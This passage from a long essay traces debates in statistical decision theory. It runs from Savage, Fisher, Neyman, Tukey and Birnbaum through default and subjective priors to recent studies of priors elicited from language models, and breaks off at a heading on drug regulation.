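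Savage and the British statistician Dennis Lindley had a second argument, which starts from the error rates that frequentists use. If you are indifferent between two tests with different Type I and Type II error rates, you should not mind if someone tosses a coin to choose between them. The coin toss amounts to a third test with error rates halfway between theirs. Extending this reasoning, Savage and Lindley showed that a coherent person must trade one kind of error for the other at the same constant rate in every experiment, and must therefore reject the null hypothesis at the same likelihood ratio in large samples as in small ones.

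The usual 5 per cent level breaks this rule. In the batch problem, an inspector who examines 20 items and keeps the Type I error rate below 5 per cent rejects the batch if at least 5 are defective. Exactly 5 defective items are 5.6 times as probable from a bad batch as from a good one. If he examines 100 items, he rejects the batch if at least 16 are defective, but exactly 16 are about 34 times as probable from a good batch as from a bad one. He can therefore reject a batch on strong evidence that it is good. An investigator who followed Neyman and Pearson could avoid this by choosing a stricter level for the larger sample, so the argument is much stronger against the 5 per cent convention than against their theory.

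Savage did find a partial justification for some familiar calculations. For example, you might weigh a potato on a balance whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and get 174.3 grams. If you had only a vague idea of its weight beforehand, your prior hardly varies within a few grams of the reading and is not enormously higher anywhere else. Your posterior is then very nearly normal around 174.3 with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and its central 95 per cent has the same limits as the usual confidence interval. The match holds when the data are precise enough that the prior has little effect on the posterior, and the sampling plan does not complicate the confidence interval.

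### The reply from frequentists

Savage also considered an experimenter who stops at 100 flies because he feels he has enough data to overthrow a theory that only about 1 per cent have red eyes. Savage thought the experimenter's reason for stopping did not affect the evidence. Peter Armitage, who later calculated the false-alarm rates for repeated tests, disagreed. He said that if an experimenter deliberately continues until the data depart far enough from a hypothesis, readers who do not know this will be misled. He considered Bayesian methods weak because they ignored the stopping rule, and asked whether a persistent experimenter could also push the true value into the tail of a posterior distribution.

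Savage answered with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls with replacement, hoping to raise the odds that the urn is mostly red at least tenfold. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever getting that lead is 1 in 27. In general, an attempt to raise the odds of a false hypothesis tenfold has at most a 1 in 10 chance of success, by the same reasoning that limits false alarms with e-values.

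This is a good answer for two definite hypotheses, but it is weaker when the parameter can take any value. Suppose a treatment has exactly no effect and a researcher's prior is spread smoothly over the possible effects. If he keeps sampling, he is certain eventually to find zero outside his 95 per cent posterior interval. Savage discussed a similar case, in which the true value is very slightly negative and an experimenter can almost certainly persuade you that it is positive. He replied that you had felt sure beforehand that the value was not so close to zero, so by your own opinions you were unlikely to be fooled. Savage's guarantee holds on average over the researcher's prior, but frequentists want a limit on errors that holds for every value of the parameter, including values the researcher considered improbable.

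Barnard now accepted only part of his earlier principle. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant to choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but he thought it mattered when testing a single hypothesis without definite alternatives. If an enthusiast for extrasensory perception keeps testing until his score is significant at the 1 in 10,000 level, Barnard would ignore the score and ask how long it took to reach it.

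The British statistician David Cox objected that a smooth prior partly prejudges the question, because it gives almost no probability to effects very close to zero. Savage agreed that such a prior is often unsuitable, but thought this was a reason to find a better prior rather than use a method that no prior could justify. He was assuming that a sound method must correspond to some prior. Cox preferred methods of more limited scope, in which all probabilities describe frequencies and nearly everyone gets the same answer. He was willing to leave personal judgment to those who used the results.

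## The objection that scientists report evidence and do not make decisions

Cox's view is part of a wider objection that applies equally to Wald's theory and Savage's. The objection is that scientists who analyse an experiment work out what the data show and publish it, leaving other people to decide later what to do. If this is right, a theory of good decisions is of little use for most statistical work, even if its axioms are sound.

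### Acceptance sampling and scientific conclusions

Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, attacked the idea that significance tests are a kind of acceptance procedure leading to decisions in Wald's sense. He blamed this idea on mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. A factory inspector tests one batch after another from the same source, so an error rate over repeated samples describes something that really happens. He also knows roughly what a mistake will cost, and he can't take back a batch once he has shipped it. Fisher thought scientists were different because they may do an experiment only once, cannot foresee how others will use the result, and can change their minds when new evidence arrives.

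Fisher also suspected an ideological difference and mentioned Soviet five-year plans. Pearson (1955), in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, answered that Russian ideas had not suddenly arrived in Britain and that the "original heresy" was his own.

The American statistician John Tukey made a calmer version of the case in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, reports that Tukey was worried about attempts to extend decision theory to all of statistics. For Tukey, to make a decision is to "act for the present as if" something were true. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence against it appears, and they reach it without considering how it will be used. An inspector who finds 4 defective items must accept the batch or send it back, but a geneticist with an unclear result can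 wait for more data.

*Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, by the political scientist Justin Esarey (2013), finds the distinction between conclusions and decisions clear as a description, but not clear enough to separate the two in statistical method. Lakens adds that Tukey did not need to worry, because most social science statistics textbooks do not discuss decision theory.

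### The replies of Neyman and Savage

Neyman applied his view, which he called "inductive behaviour", to studies done out of scientific curiosity as well as to those with an immediate practical purpose. A scientist who rejects a hypothesis may, for example, plan the next experiment as if it were false. Neyman (1957) described this step as an act of will rather than any kind of reasoning, and told agricultural researchers that the significance level was entirely theirs to choose. A scientist who fears false discoveries can therefore set a stricter one.

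Fisher had complained that Wald knew nothing about the design of experiments. Neyman replied by listing the pages of Wald's book that contained the words "experimentation", "experiments" or "experimenter", which came to 58 out of 167. He also pointed out that Laplace and Gauss had already attached losses to faulty judgments. Neither point answers Fisher's main complaint, that scientists do not know what those losses are.

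Savage gave a better answer to the objection, arguing that the same probabilities can serve science and business because his theory keeps them separate from utilities. A chemist can therefore state a posterior for the strength of a new alloy without knowing whether a reader wants to build a bridge with it or test a theory of metals. But the chemist needs a prior to do this, and Fisher disliked priors at least as much as loss functions.

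### Deciding to act and deciding that something is true

Cox conceded in 1958 that one could call an inference a decision to make a certain statement. But he thought the hard part was working out which kinds of statement are useful and exactly what they mean, whereas Wald's theory starts from a fixed list of possible decisions.

*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) distinguishes two meanings of "decision". A decision in the behavioural sense is a choice to act, as when a lamp manufacturer withholds a batch. A geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked makes a decision in the evidential sense, by concluding that there is good evidence of a link. The word "reject" is then incomplete without the error rates of the test. Birnbaum considered a rejection strong evidence if the test had a Type I error rate of 6 per cent and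 a Type II error rate of 8 per cent, but worthless if both rates were 50 per cent, since tossing a coin would do as well.

The mathematics of Neyman and Pearson is the same under the evidential and behavioural interpretations. Pearson told Birnbaum in 1974 that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential, and that people had since concentrated on the behavioural interpretation, often "to an absurd extent". The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) defended Pearson's view, in which tests help scientists tell genuine effects from spurious ones while controlling error rates.

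Birnbaum used the distinction between reporting evidence and making decisions against Savage and Lindley's argument that a coherent person must trade the two kinds of error at a constant rate. Suppose a geneticist wants to know whether a gene lies on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2, and can choose among three tests. For each result, the last two columns show its probability if it is correct divided by its probability if it is wrong.

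| Test | Error rate if the gene is on 1 | Error rate if it is on 2 | Result "chromosome 1" | Result "chromosome 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | Conclusive | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10% | 10 | Conclusive |
| C | 5% | 5% | 19 | 19 |

The geneticist has no reason to prefer A to B. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average error rate of 5 per cent for both kinds of error, the same as C. She must therefore be indifferent among all three, according to Savage and Lindley's argument. But if she has strong evidence for the position of every other gene in the system, she may prefer C because it is certain to complete the map to the same standard. If her evidence for the other genes is conclusive, she may prefer A or B because C can never give her a conclusive result.

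Both preferences are reasonable, so Birnbaum was right that the argument fails against scientists who care about the strength of their evidence. Neither preference violates Savage's axioms, however. The coin toss and test C lead to the wrong chromosome equally often, but they differ in how often they lead to weak, strong and conclusive evidence. If a scientist cares about these consequences, she can hold either preference and still maximize expected utility.

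Birnbaum admitted that no precise theory governed the evidential use of tests, so a geneticist using them this way has no rule for choosing between error rates of 1 and 5 per cent, 2 and 2, or 5 and 1. He also recognized that the same finding can serve as evidence and inform a decision. Evidence that two genes are linked can go into a chromosome map, and it can also help a family decide whether to have another child.

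### Reports for readers who disagree

A published result usually has many readers, with different priors and different things to lose. Even an author who accepts Wald's theory then has no single loss function to use. Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, compare two ways of judging a report *c*(*X*) based on data *X*. If a reader *a* has to follow the report as an instruction, the expected loss by that reader's own probabilities is the decision risk,

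E*ₐ*[L(*c*(*X*), *θ*)].

If the reader can instead treat the report as information and choose the best action *d*, the expected loss is the communication risk,

E*ₐ*[min over *d* of E*ₐ*[L(*d*, *θ*) | *c*(*X*)]].

Suppose a trusting dealer and a wary one have the same opinions and costs as the producer and the buyer in Savage's group problem, but each dealer can decide separately whether to accept or return goods.

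| What the inspector publishes | Expected cost, trusting dealer | Expected cost, wary dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether he found 5 or more defective items | £105 | £259 |
| The verdict of Savage's group minimax rule | £132 | £201 |
| The number of defective items | £105 | £174 |

The number is best for both dealers, since each can apply his own threshold. Savage's compromise is useful only if they have to act together.

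Andrews and Shapiro's main example is a trial of deworming drugs. Children who took the drug gained 0.9 kg on average, and those on a placebo gained 1.0 kg. Suppose everyone agrees that deworming cannot reduce a child's weight. The estimated effect of −0.1 kg must then be wrong, and zero would be closer to the truth. In Wald's theory, replacing negative estimates with zero dominates reporting them unchanged. But a reader who sees only the zero cannot tell −0.1 from −0.5, which would be stronger evidence against a large benefit. Readers who see the original figure can replace it with zero themselves. In a review of 22 estimates of this effect, four were negative, and the researchers had not replaced any of them with zero.

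The same reasoning reverses Stein's result. The improved James–Stein estimates turn many different sets of averages into zeros, so a reader who sees the zeros cannot recover the averages. In general, no report has a lower communication risk for any reader than a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. Fisher introduced sufficiency in 1922, in the paper where he wrote that the object of statistical methods was the reduction of data.

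Sometimes no report is good by both standards. If several drugs do equally well in a trial, an instruction to doctors should name one of them, at random if necessary, because a patient with no drug is worse off. A report meant to inform them should say that the trial was inconclusive, so that they can use whatever else they know. UpToDate, a publisher of clinical advice, does this for a common class of antidepressants and tells doctors to consider factors such as the patient's preference. Andrews and Shapiro prove that in their version of this problem, every rule that is admissible by one standard is inadmissible by the other.

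Communication risk also explains why economists discuss what "drives" their estimates, which would be irrelevant if only accuracy counted. Andrews's *Recent Developments in Econometrics for Transparency and Communication* discusses a study that found that the slave trade lowered trust in Africa. The study used a group's distance from the coast to isolate the effect of the trade, which is valid only if distance did not affect trust in other ways. If the authors publish their estimate and a number *s* for its sensitivity to this assumption, a reader who thinks the assumption is wrong by an amount *b* can subtract *s* · *b* from the estimate.

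This model supports Fisher and Tukey's description of what scientists do, but it still relies on decision theory, because each reader has a prior and minimizes an expected loss. It also assumes that reading takes no effort. Armstrong and colleagues describe work by Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy, who suppose that readers' attention is limited and a journal editor must choose what to publish. The editor should then publish only results that would change a policy, and the best rule resembles a one-sided significance test.

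### Whether researchers already follow Wald

In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, the economist Charles Manski (2020) argues that his field never embraced statistical decision theory. A 1950 volume that helped found modern econometrics does not mention it, and its 1953 successor mentions it once, briefly. Economists estimate a model and then often act as if the estimate were exactly right. Manski suggests that many researchers lost interest in decisions and wanted scientific understanding instead. The calculations are also hard, because finding the best decision rule can mean working out the risk of every candidate rule in every possible state.

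Armstrong and colleagues reply that ordinary practice already fits Wald's theory, and they go through a typical randomized trial to show it:

- The researcher limits the Type I error rate to 5 per cent and chooses a sample large enough to give 80 per cent power against the smallest effect of interest. These are limits on risk when every error of a given type has the same loss.
- She assigns treatments at random. Without randomization, no test could guarantee to detect an effect more often than it raises false alarms.
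- She registers a preanalysis plan, which commits her to a decision rule before she sees the data. Wald's risk is a property of such a rule.
- She reports the difference between the two averages, which is the minimax estimate for any loss that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it.

This refutes the claim that these practices have no basis in decision theory, but Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether the justification is satisfactory. Manski has a different objection, that tests control how often errors happen without accounting for how much harm each one does.

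### The losses behind a 5 per cent test

One way to judge the justification is to work out which losses would make the usual test the best choice. Suppose a trial compares a new treatment with an old one, and the researcher recommends the new one if its average result is better by at least 1.645 standard errors, which is a one-sided 5 per cent test. This test is minimax if the weighted worst-case risks of the two mistakes are equal.

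If all errors of one type are equally bad, the worst-case risks with 80 per cent power are 5 per cent for a false positive and 20 per cent for a false negative, so a false positive must count for 4 times as much as a false negative. This ignores any effect smaller than the one used to calculate the power. If missing a tiny benefit is as bad as missing a large one, the false negative rate can approach 95 per cent, and the weight on a false positive rises to 19.

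It is more natural to suppose that the loss is proportional to the difference between the treatments. If the new treatment is really better by *t* standard errors, the expected loss from wrongly keeping the old one is

*t* · Φ(1.645 − *t*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This is largest when *t* is about 1.5, where it equals 0.837. If the new treatment is worse by *t*, the expected loss from wrongly adopting it is *t* · Φ(−1.645 − *t*), which never exceeds 0.0082. The ratio of the two is about 102. Tetenov (2009), in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria*, derived the exact solutions for problems of this kind.

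| What counts as a loss | Worst case, wrongly adopting | Worst case, wrongly keeping | Implied weight on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, ignoring small effects | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Any error | 5% | 95% | 19 |
| The benefit patients lose, in standard errors | 0.0082 | 0.837 | 102 |

If harm from a bad new treatment counts for no more than an equal benefit missed, the minimax-regret rule is to choose the treatment with the higher average, however small the difference. This amounts to a test at the 50 per cent level. Manski calculates that in a trial with 145 patients in each group, where each patient either recovers or does not, this rule loses at most about 1 recovery per 100 future patients, in expectation, while the usual test can lose 5. For instance, if about half the patients recover and the new treatment cures 8.5 more in every 100, the test will miss the improvement 58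 per cent of the time.

A regulator might have good reasons to favour the old treatment, such as its longer safety record, but it is very unlikely that anyone deliberately chose a ratio of 102 to 1. The figure of 4 to 1 is not much better founded. Armstrong and colleagues note that researchers often start with the sample they can afford, then work backwards to an effect size that the sample could detect with 80 per cent power. The same threshold fits three very different sets of values, so the test's fit with Wald's theory is weak evidence that researchers follow the theory.

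Scientists can avoid the charge by saying that "significant" is a report and not a decision. They must then defend it as a report, and by Andrews and Shapiro's standard, stating only whether a result is significant is worse than giving the estimate and its standard error, from which any reader can work out the significance.

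## The difficulty of stating priors and utilities, and the turn to default priors

A scientist who wants to follow Savage completely despite these objections needs a joint prior over all the unknown quantities in her problem and a utility for every possible outcome. The axioms imply that a coherent person has these numbers, but finding them is very hard.

### Counting the numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to predict house prices from ten features, such as floor area and age. In a regression model, each feature has an unknown coefficient that measures how much it adds to the price. If she assumes that her beliefs about the ten coefficients follow a joint normal distribution, she must state 10 means, 10 variances and 45 correlations, one for each pair. She also needs a prior for how widely real prices scatter around the predictions, which usually takes two more numbers, for a total of 67.

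She can't choose these numbers one at a time. If she sets the correlations between the first and second coefficients and between the second and third at 0.9, the correlation between the first and third must be at least 0.62 for any joint distribution to fit her answers.

Without the normal assumption, stating a joint prior for ten coefficients is impractical. Even if a statistician considers only whether each coefficient is positive or negative, she must assign probabilities to 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 numbers because the probabilities must sum to one. If she divides the range of each coefficient into five parts, she needs 9,765,624 numbers.

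The number of utilities to state grows in the same way. A drug with ten possible side effects has 1,024 possible outcomes for a patient. Once a doctor has chosen two outcomes to set the zero and unit of her scale, Savage's method requires her to compare each of the other 1,022 with a lottery. If she assumes that the harms add up, nine comparisons are enough. Most Bayesian analyses avoid the problem by stopping at the posterior or adopting a conventional loss such as squared error.

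### Asking experts

Elicitation is the work of turning a person's knowledge into a probability distribution. Statisticians usually ask the person for a few quantiles, such as the value that an unknown quantity has a 50 or 95 per cent chance of falling below, and then fit a curve to the answers.

For example, a production engineer might say that a batch is equally likely to be more or less than 3.6 per cent defective, and has a 5 per cent chance of being more than 14.6 per cent defective. The prior proportional to (1 − *p*)^18, which represented the record of good batches, fits both answers, but so does a normal curve for the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The engineer's answers therefore cannot show which curve is right, although the first gives a 0.11 per cent chance that more than 30 per cent of the batch is defective and the second gives 0.42 per cent.

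A group of experts must also arrive at one distribution. In SHELF, a protocol developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the experts write down their own judgments, discuss them, and agree on what an impartial observer might believe after listening. The mathematician Roger Cooke instead combines their separate distributions by a formula that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, points out that a forceful person can dominate a discussion. He also notes that a formula produces a distribution that nobody believes, and de Finetti would hardly have counted such a distribution as a prior.

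*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) describes 107 expert panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 test questions each, and shows that the way experts' judgments are combined greatly affects the error. In 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value, because a few guesses were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced this to 3.8 times the true value, and weighting the experts by performance reduced it to 2.2.

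People also tend to be overconfident. O'Hagan reports that when people gave ranges they were 95 per cent certain contained the true value, as few as 65 per cent of the ranges did so in some studies. Researchers may contribute to this by unconsciously picking quantities with surprising values.

His own experiments suggest another reason. He asked people on his courses to imagine driving a passenger 22 miles to Heathrow Airport on a Friday evening, a 33-minute journey in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95 per cent confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but people seem to think of a very likely range and pay little attention to the percentage.

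The order of questions also affects the probabilities people give. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and for the probability that they had more than 2 million. Those who saw the larger number first gave higher probabilities for both.

The American statistician James Berger (2006), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, recalls a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters. The engineers were statistically sophisticated and he trained them extensively, but the distributions they gave at first almost never overlapped, and there was confusion about what a positive correlation meant. The elicitation was one of the largest he had seen, but he still used default priors for the vast majority of the parameters.

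Even Lindley, Savage's ally against error rates, wrote in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (Lindley, 1990) that the most important objection to the Bayesian view "rightly says that probabilities are hard to assess". He compared the problem to making maps, where Euclid supplied the geometry but accuracy also required triangulation, good instruments and a theory of measurement errors. Lindley thought Savage had done for statistics what Euclid did for mapmaking, but that nobody had yet developed the tools to measure probabilities well.

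Lindley began to develop a theory of the errors people make when stating probabilities. He showed that if a person's stated probabilities always add up correctly, then under some further assumptions the variance of the errors is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Someone who is typically wrong by 10 percentage points near 50 per cent would be wrong by 6 points near 10 per cent. He also argued, correctly, that the likelihood is as much a matter of judgment as the prior, but scientists accept statistical models more readily because they think they can test them.

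### Jeffreys's rule and reference priors

The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that anyone could calculate from the statistical model, without consulting an expert. In 1946 he proposed

π(*θ*) ∝ √I(*θ*), where I(*θ*) = E[(d log Pr(*x* | *θ*)/d*θ*)²].

I(*θ*) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a value of *θ* from its neighbours. The rule answers Fisher's objection that a flat prior on one scale is not flat on another. Suppose a second statistician describes the same unknown by *φ*, some function of *θ*. By the chain rule, I(*φ*) = I(*θ*) · (d*θ*/d*φ*)², and therefore

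√I(*φ*) = √I(*θ*) · |d*θ*/d*φ*|.

This is exactly how a probability density changes when one changes the scale, so both statisticians end up with the same beliefs.

For the number of defective items in a sample of fixed size *n*, the Fisher information is *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so Jeffreys's prior is proportional to *p*^(−1/2) · (1 − *p*)^(−1/2). This prior is flat on the angle that Fisher used in 1922 to show that flat priors are arbitrary.

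Jeffreys's rule can give badly wrong answers when a problem has several parameters. Suppose someone weighs each of many thousands of potatoes twice, on a balance whose errors are normal with an unknown standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 1 gram, he will be almost certain that it is 0.71 grams if he uses the general form of the rule. Jeffreys himself departed from the rule in problems of this sort.

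In 1979 the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed reference priors, which he and Berger later developed for problems with many parameters. A reference prior is the one from which the data are expected to teach the most. More exactly, it maximizes the expected value of

∫ π(*θ* | *x*) · log[π(*θ* | *x*)/π(*θ*)] d*θ*

as the experiment grows without limit. With one parameter and a large sample, the posterior is usually close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(*n*I(*θ*)). The expected gain is then a constant plus ∫ π(*θ*) · log[√I(*θ*)/π(*θ*)] d*θ*, which is largest when π is proportional to √I. This gives Jeffreys's rule again. With several parameters, the statistician takes them in order of interest, and for the balance the method gives the correct standard deviation.

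Default priors can also satisfy frequentists. Berger describes a psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, who wanted a 95 per cent interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease. This depends on three unknown proportions: how common the disease is, and how often patients with and without it test positive. Berger told him to draw each proportion from its posterior under Jeffreys's prior, calculate the probability, and repeat this 10,000 times. Mossman set this up on a spreadsheet in a few hours. In simulations with samples of 20, the resulting intervals missed the true value between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent of the time in the three cases Berger lists. Intervals from a standard method missed it between 0.2 and 4.4 per cent of the time and were longer on average.

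### The cost in coherence

Jeffreys's rule averages over all the data that the experiment might have produced, so the prior depends on how the experimenter planned to stop. If he continues until he has *r* successes, he expects to need *r*/*p* trials. The Fisher information is then *r*/(*p*²(1 − *p*)), and the prior is proportional to

*p*^(−1) · (1 − *p*)^(−1/2).

For the coin that gave 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior probability that it favours tails is 3.9 per cent if the researcher planned 12 tosses, and 2.5 per cent if he planned to stop at the third tail. This dependence on the plan violates the likelihood principle. Berger says that objectivity requires accepting such violations and that they are usually tiny. For Savage's flies, the posterior mean is 6.4 per cent under one plan and 6.0 per cent under the other.

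The second prior is also improper. It rises so steeply near zero that its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, although the posterior is one once there has been a success. Improper priors can lead to losing bets. Suppose a measurement *x* has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and a scientist with a flat prior always offers even odds on whether the true value is below *x*. An opponent bets that it is, but only when *x* is positive. He wins more than half of his bets whatever the true value is. He wins 59 per cent of them if it is 1, and all of them if it is zero or negative. Berger replies that betting coherence is too strict a standard for someone who only wants to communicate information.

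In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described the marginalization paradox, in which two Bayesians with the same relevant information cannot agree. In Berger's example, Ann wants to know the correlation *ρ* between people's heights and weights. She uses a widely recommended improper prior for the model's five parameters. Her posterior for *ρ* depends on the data only through the sample correlation *r*, whose distribution depends only on *ρ*. Bob, who sees only *r*, should therefore be able to reach Ann's posterior from some prior for *ρ* alone, but no such prior exists. If Ann's prior were proper, Bob could use her prior for *ρ* and reach the same posterior.

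A reference prior avoids the paradox in this case, but Ann's analysis is hard to dismiss because her intervals have exactly the right frequentist coverage. Berger also argues that subjective Bayesians do no better in practice, because an expert who spent three hours on all five parameters would almost certainly give a different prior for *ρ* than if she had spent all three hours on *ρ*.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

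Default priors cause more serious trouble in tests. Suppose a researcher gives a 50 per cent prior probability to a coin being exactly fair, and spreads the rest evenly over all other chances of heads. The table shows the smallest number of heads that is significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test.

| Tosses | Heads | Posterior probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 42% |
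| 10,000 | 5,099 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,981 | 99% |

A fair coin tossed 10,000 times has a probability of 0.0011 of giving exactly 5,099 heads. If the coin is not fair, spreading the prior probability evenly over its possible chances of heads makes all 10,001 counts equally probable, so this one has a probability of 0.0001. The result is therefore strong evidence for fairness by Bayes's theorem, even though it is significant evidence against fairness by Fisher's standard. Jeffreys had noticed such conflicts, and Lindley made them famous in 1957.

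As with the batches, a stricter significance level in large samples would remove part of the conflict. But the Bayesian's answer depends heavily on which biases he considers possible. If he assumes that a biased coin is equally likely to have any chance of heads between 48 and 52 per cent, the probability that the coin is fair falls from 92 to 31 per cent. In estimation, 10,000 tosses would make such a choice almost irrelevant. In a test about a quantity with no upper or lower limit, an improper prior gives no answer, because its height is arbitrary. Berger accepts that in most testing problems the best one can hope for is an agreed convention.

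### Berger against Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's case for default priors alongside *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Michael Goldstein's defence of subjective ones. Berger's case was largely practical. He argued that scientists and regulators come to statistics for an appearance of objectivity, that most people who analyse data are not statisticians, and that experts' time is better spent building the model than stating priors.

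Goldstein answered with cases where experts' opinions had been useful. His group asked software testers at the telecommunications company BT where they expected faults, and used their answers to choose tests. Eight tests chosen this way were together more efficient than the 233 the team had designed. In another case, engineers had spent a year adjusting a computer model of an oil field with 650 wells to fit past production. A method that used subjective judgments found a fit four times as good, by the company's own measure, in 32 runs of four hours each.

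Goldstein also compared two people who each get 9 out of 10 right. Joan says whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and Harry predicts coin flips by extrasensory perception (ESP). The likelihoods are identical. If someone who is not guessing is equally likely to have any success rate between 50 and 100 per cent, the result multiplies the odds that the person is not guessing by 18.5. This would raise an even chance that Joan has the skill to 95 per cent, but a one-in-a-million chance that Harry has ESP to only about one in 54,000. Goldstein thinks a default analysis of Harry's result avoids the real question, which is whether he has ESP.

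Goldstein feared that the word "objective" would hide such gaps. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told an English court that the chance of two cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million, a figure apparently obtained by squaring the chance of one death. Goldstein argued that default priors in a more elaborate model could introduce much the same error in a form far harder to detect.

O'Hagan's comment on the two papers, *Science, subjectivity and software* (2006), called objective Bayes a "dangerous heresy", and he admitted that he had chosen inflammatory language. Kadane's comment, *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (2006), began with a line from the Eagles, "Every form of comfort has its price."

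The two sides were closer in practice than this suggests. Berger called subjective analysis indispensable, and Goldstein allowed automatic priors where the data are plentiful or the question does not justify the effort. Goldstein also admitted that he could not remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that had followed the usual formal rules. Analysts learn things they had not anticipated and think of new arguments while they work. He preferred to state only means, variances and covariances, and update those directly. For the ten coefficients, this takes 65 numbers and no assumption of a normal distribution. This approach is closer to what people can specify, but it lacks the complete set of probabilities in Savage's theorem.

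### Weakly informative priors and sets of priors

In a 2006 blog post about Berger's article, the statistician Andrew Gelman said he thought Berger favoured improper priors too much. As a compromise, he recommended proper priors that are vague or only weakly informative. A weakly informative prior rules out absurd values without expressing everything the researcher knows.

Suppose a coefficient says how much a risk factor changes the logarithm of the odds of a disease. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 100, though it looks cautious, gives a 92 per cent probability that the factor multiplies or divides the odds by more than 22,000. With a standard deviation of 2.5, that probability is less than 1 in 10,000, and the prior still allows any realistic effect. A researcher with ten coefficients on comparable scales can use this prior for all of them and state one number instead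 of 65.

Berger warned that vague proper priors are not always safe. If an improper prior fails to give a proper posterior, cutting it off at a large value only hides the problem, since the answer may change when the cut-off is doubled. A weakly informative prior avoids this if its scale comes from knowledge of the subject, but it is then a mild subjective prior that someone has to defend.

Another response to vagueness is to use a set of priors. In de Finetti's betting terms, a person may name a lower price at which he would buy a ticket and a higher one at which he would sell, instead of a single price for both. Such prices can still avoid a sure loss. The statistician Peter Walley gave the fullest defence of this approach, called imprecise probability or robust Bayesian analysis, in a 1991 book.

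Using a set of priors also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem. The probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3, so someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But a person with a set of priors may be unable to rank some acts, which Savage's first postulate does not allow.

An inspector who cannot choose among the three priors for his batch could use them all. After finding 4 defective items in 20, he would put the probability of a broken contract between 65 and 95 per cent. If he returns batches when this probability exceeds 50 per cent, he would return this one, but with a threshold of 80 per cent he could not decide. Berger finds the foundations of this approach compelling, but says it did not catch on because the sets of priors that are easy to work with give intervals too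 wide to be useful, and narrower sets are hard to compute with.

### Priors from language models

Language models have made it easy to ask for a prior. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, described a prediction task to one in 100 different wordings, asked each time for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient, and combined the answers into one prior. They used it to predict urinary infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With this prior, their predictions reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than with a standard normal prior.

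The benefit was modest in other tests. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models about 178 quantities, such as the average weight of American adults with a given combination of conditions. They chose the combinations at random, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The models' priors were about as useful as five real observations.

Language models are even more overconfident than people. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models gave better estimates, but letting models reason for longer did not consistently help.

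Most researchers compared priors elicited from language models with vague ones, which are easy to beat. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared them with the best of several standard priors centred on zero. They chose 18 data sets by a rule fixed in advance and used only 20 observations from each. The language model's prior clearly improved predictions on six data sets, by 2 to 7 per cent, and made them worse on four, by 9 to 57 per cent. They used a small, cheap model, so a stronger one might do better.

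They also tried New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. The model's prior reduced the prediction error by 6 per cent with 20 sales, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 sales.

The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors were almost the same across repeated answers, different wordings and models from two companies, with correlations of at least 0.89. An analyst who treated the 20 answers as independent expert opinions would become very confident in a wrong value. Much of the error arose because the models described how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes that relationship with the other features held fixed.

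Zou and Liu recommend keeping the model's guesses but ignoring its stated uncertainty, and using the data to decide how much weight to give the guesses. In the simplest case, this is James–Stein shrinkage towards the model's guess instead of towards zero. They tested a problem whose true coefficients were random, so the model's guesses were bound to mislead. Their approach reduced the harm about fourfold compared with using the model's stated uncertainty.

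## Drug regulation and the fixed error rate, 1962 to 2026

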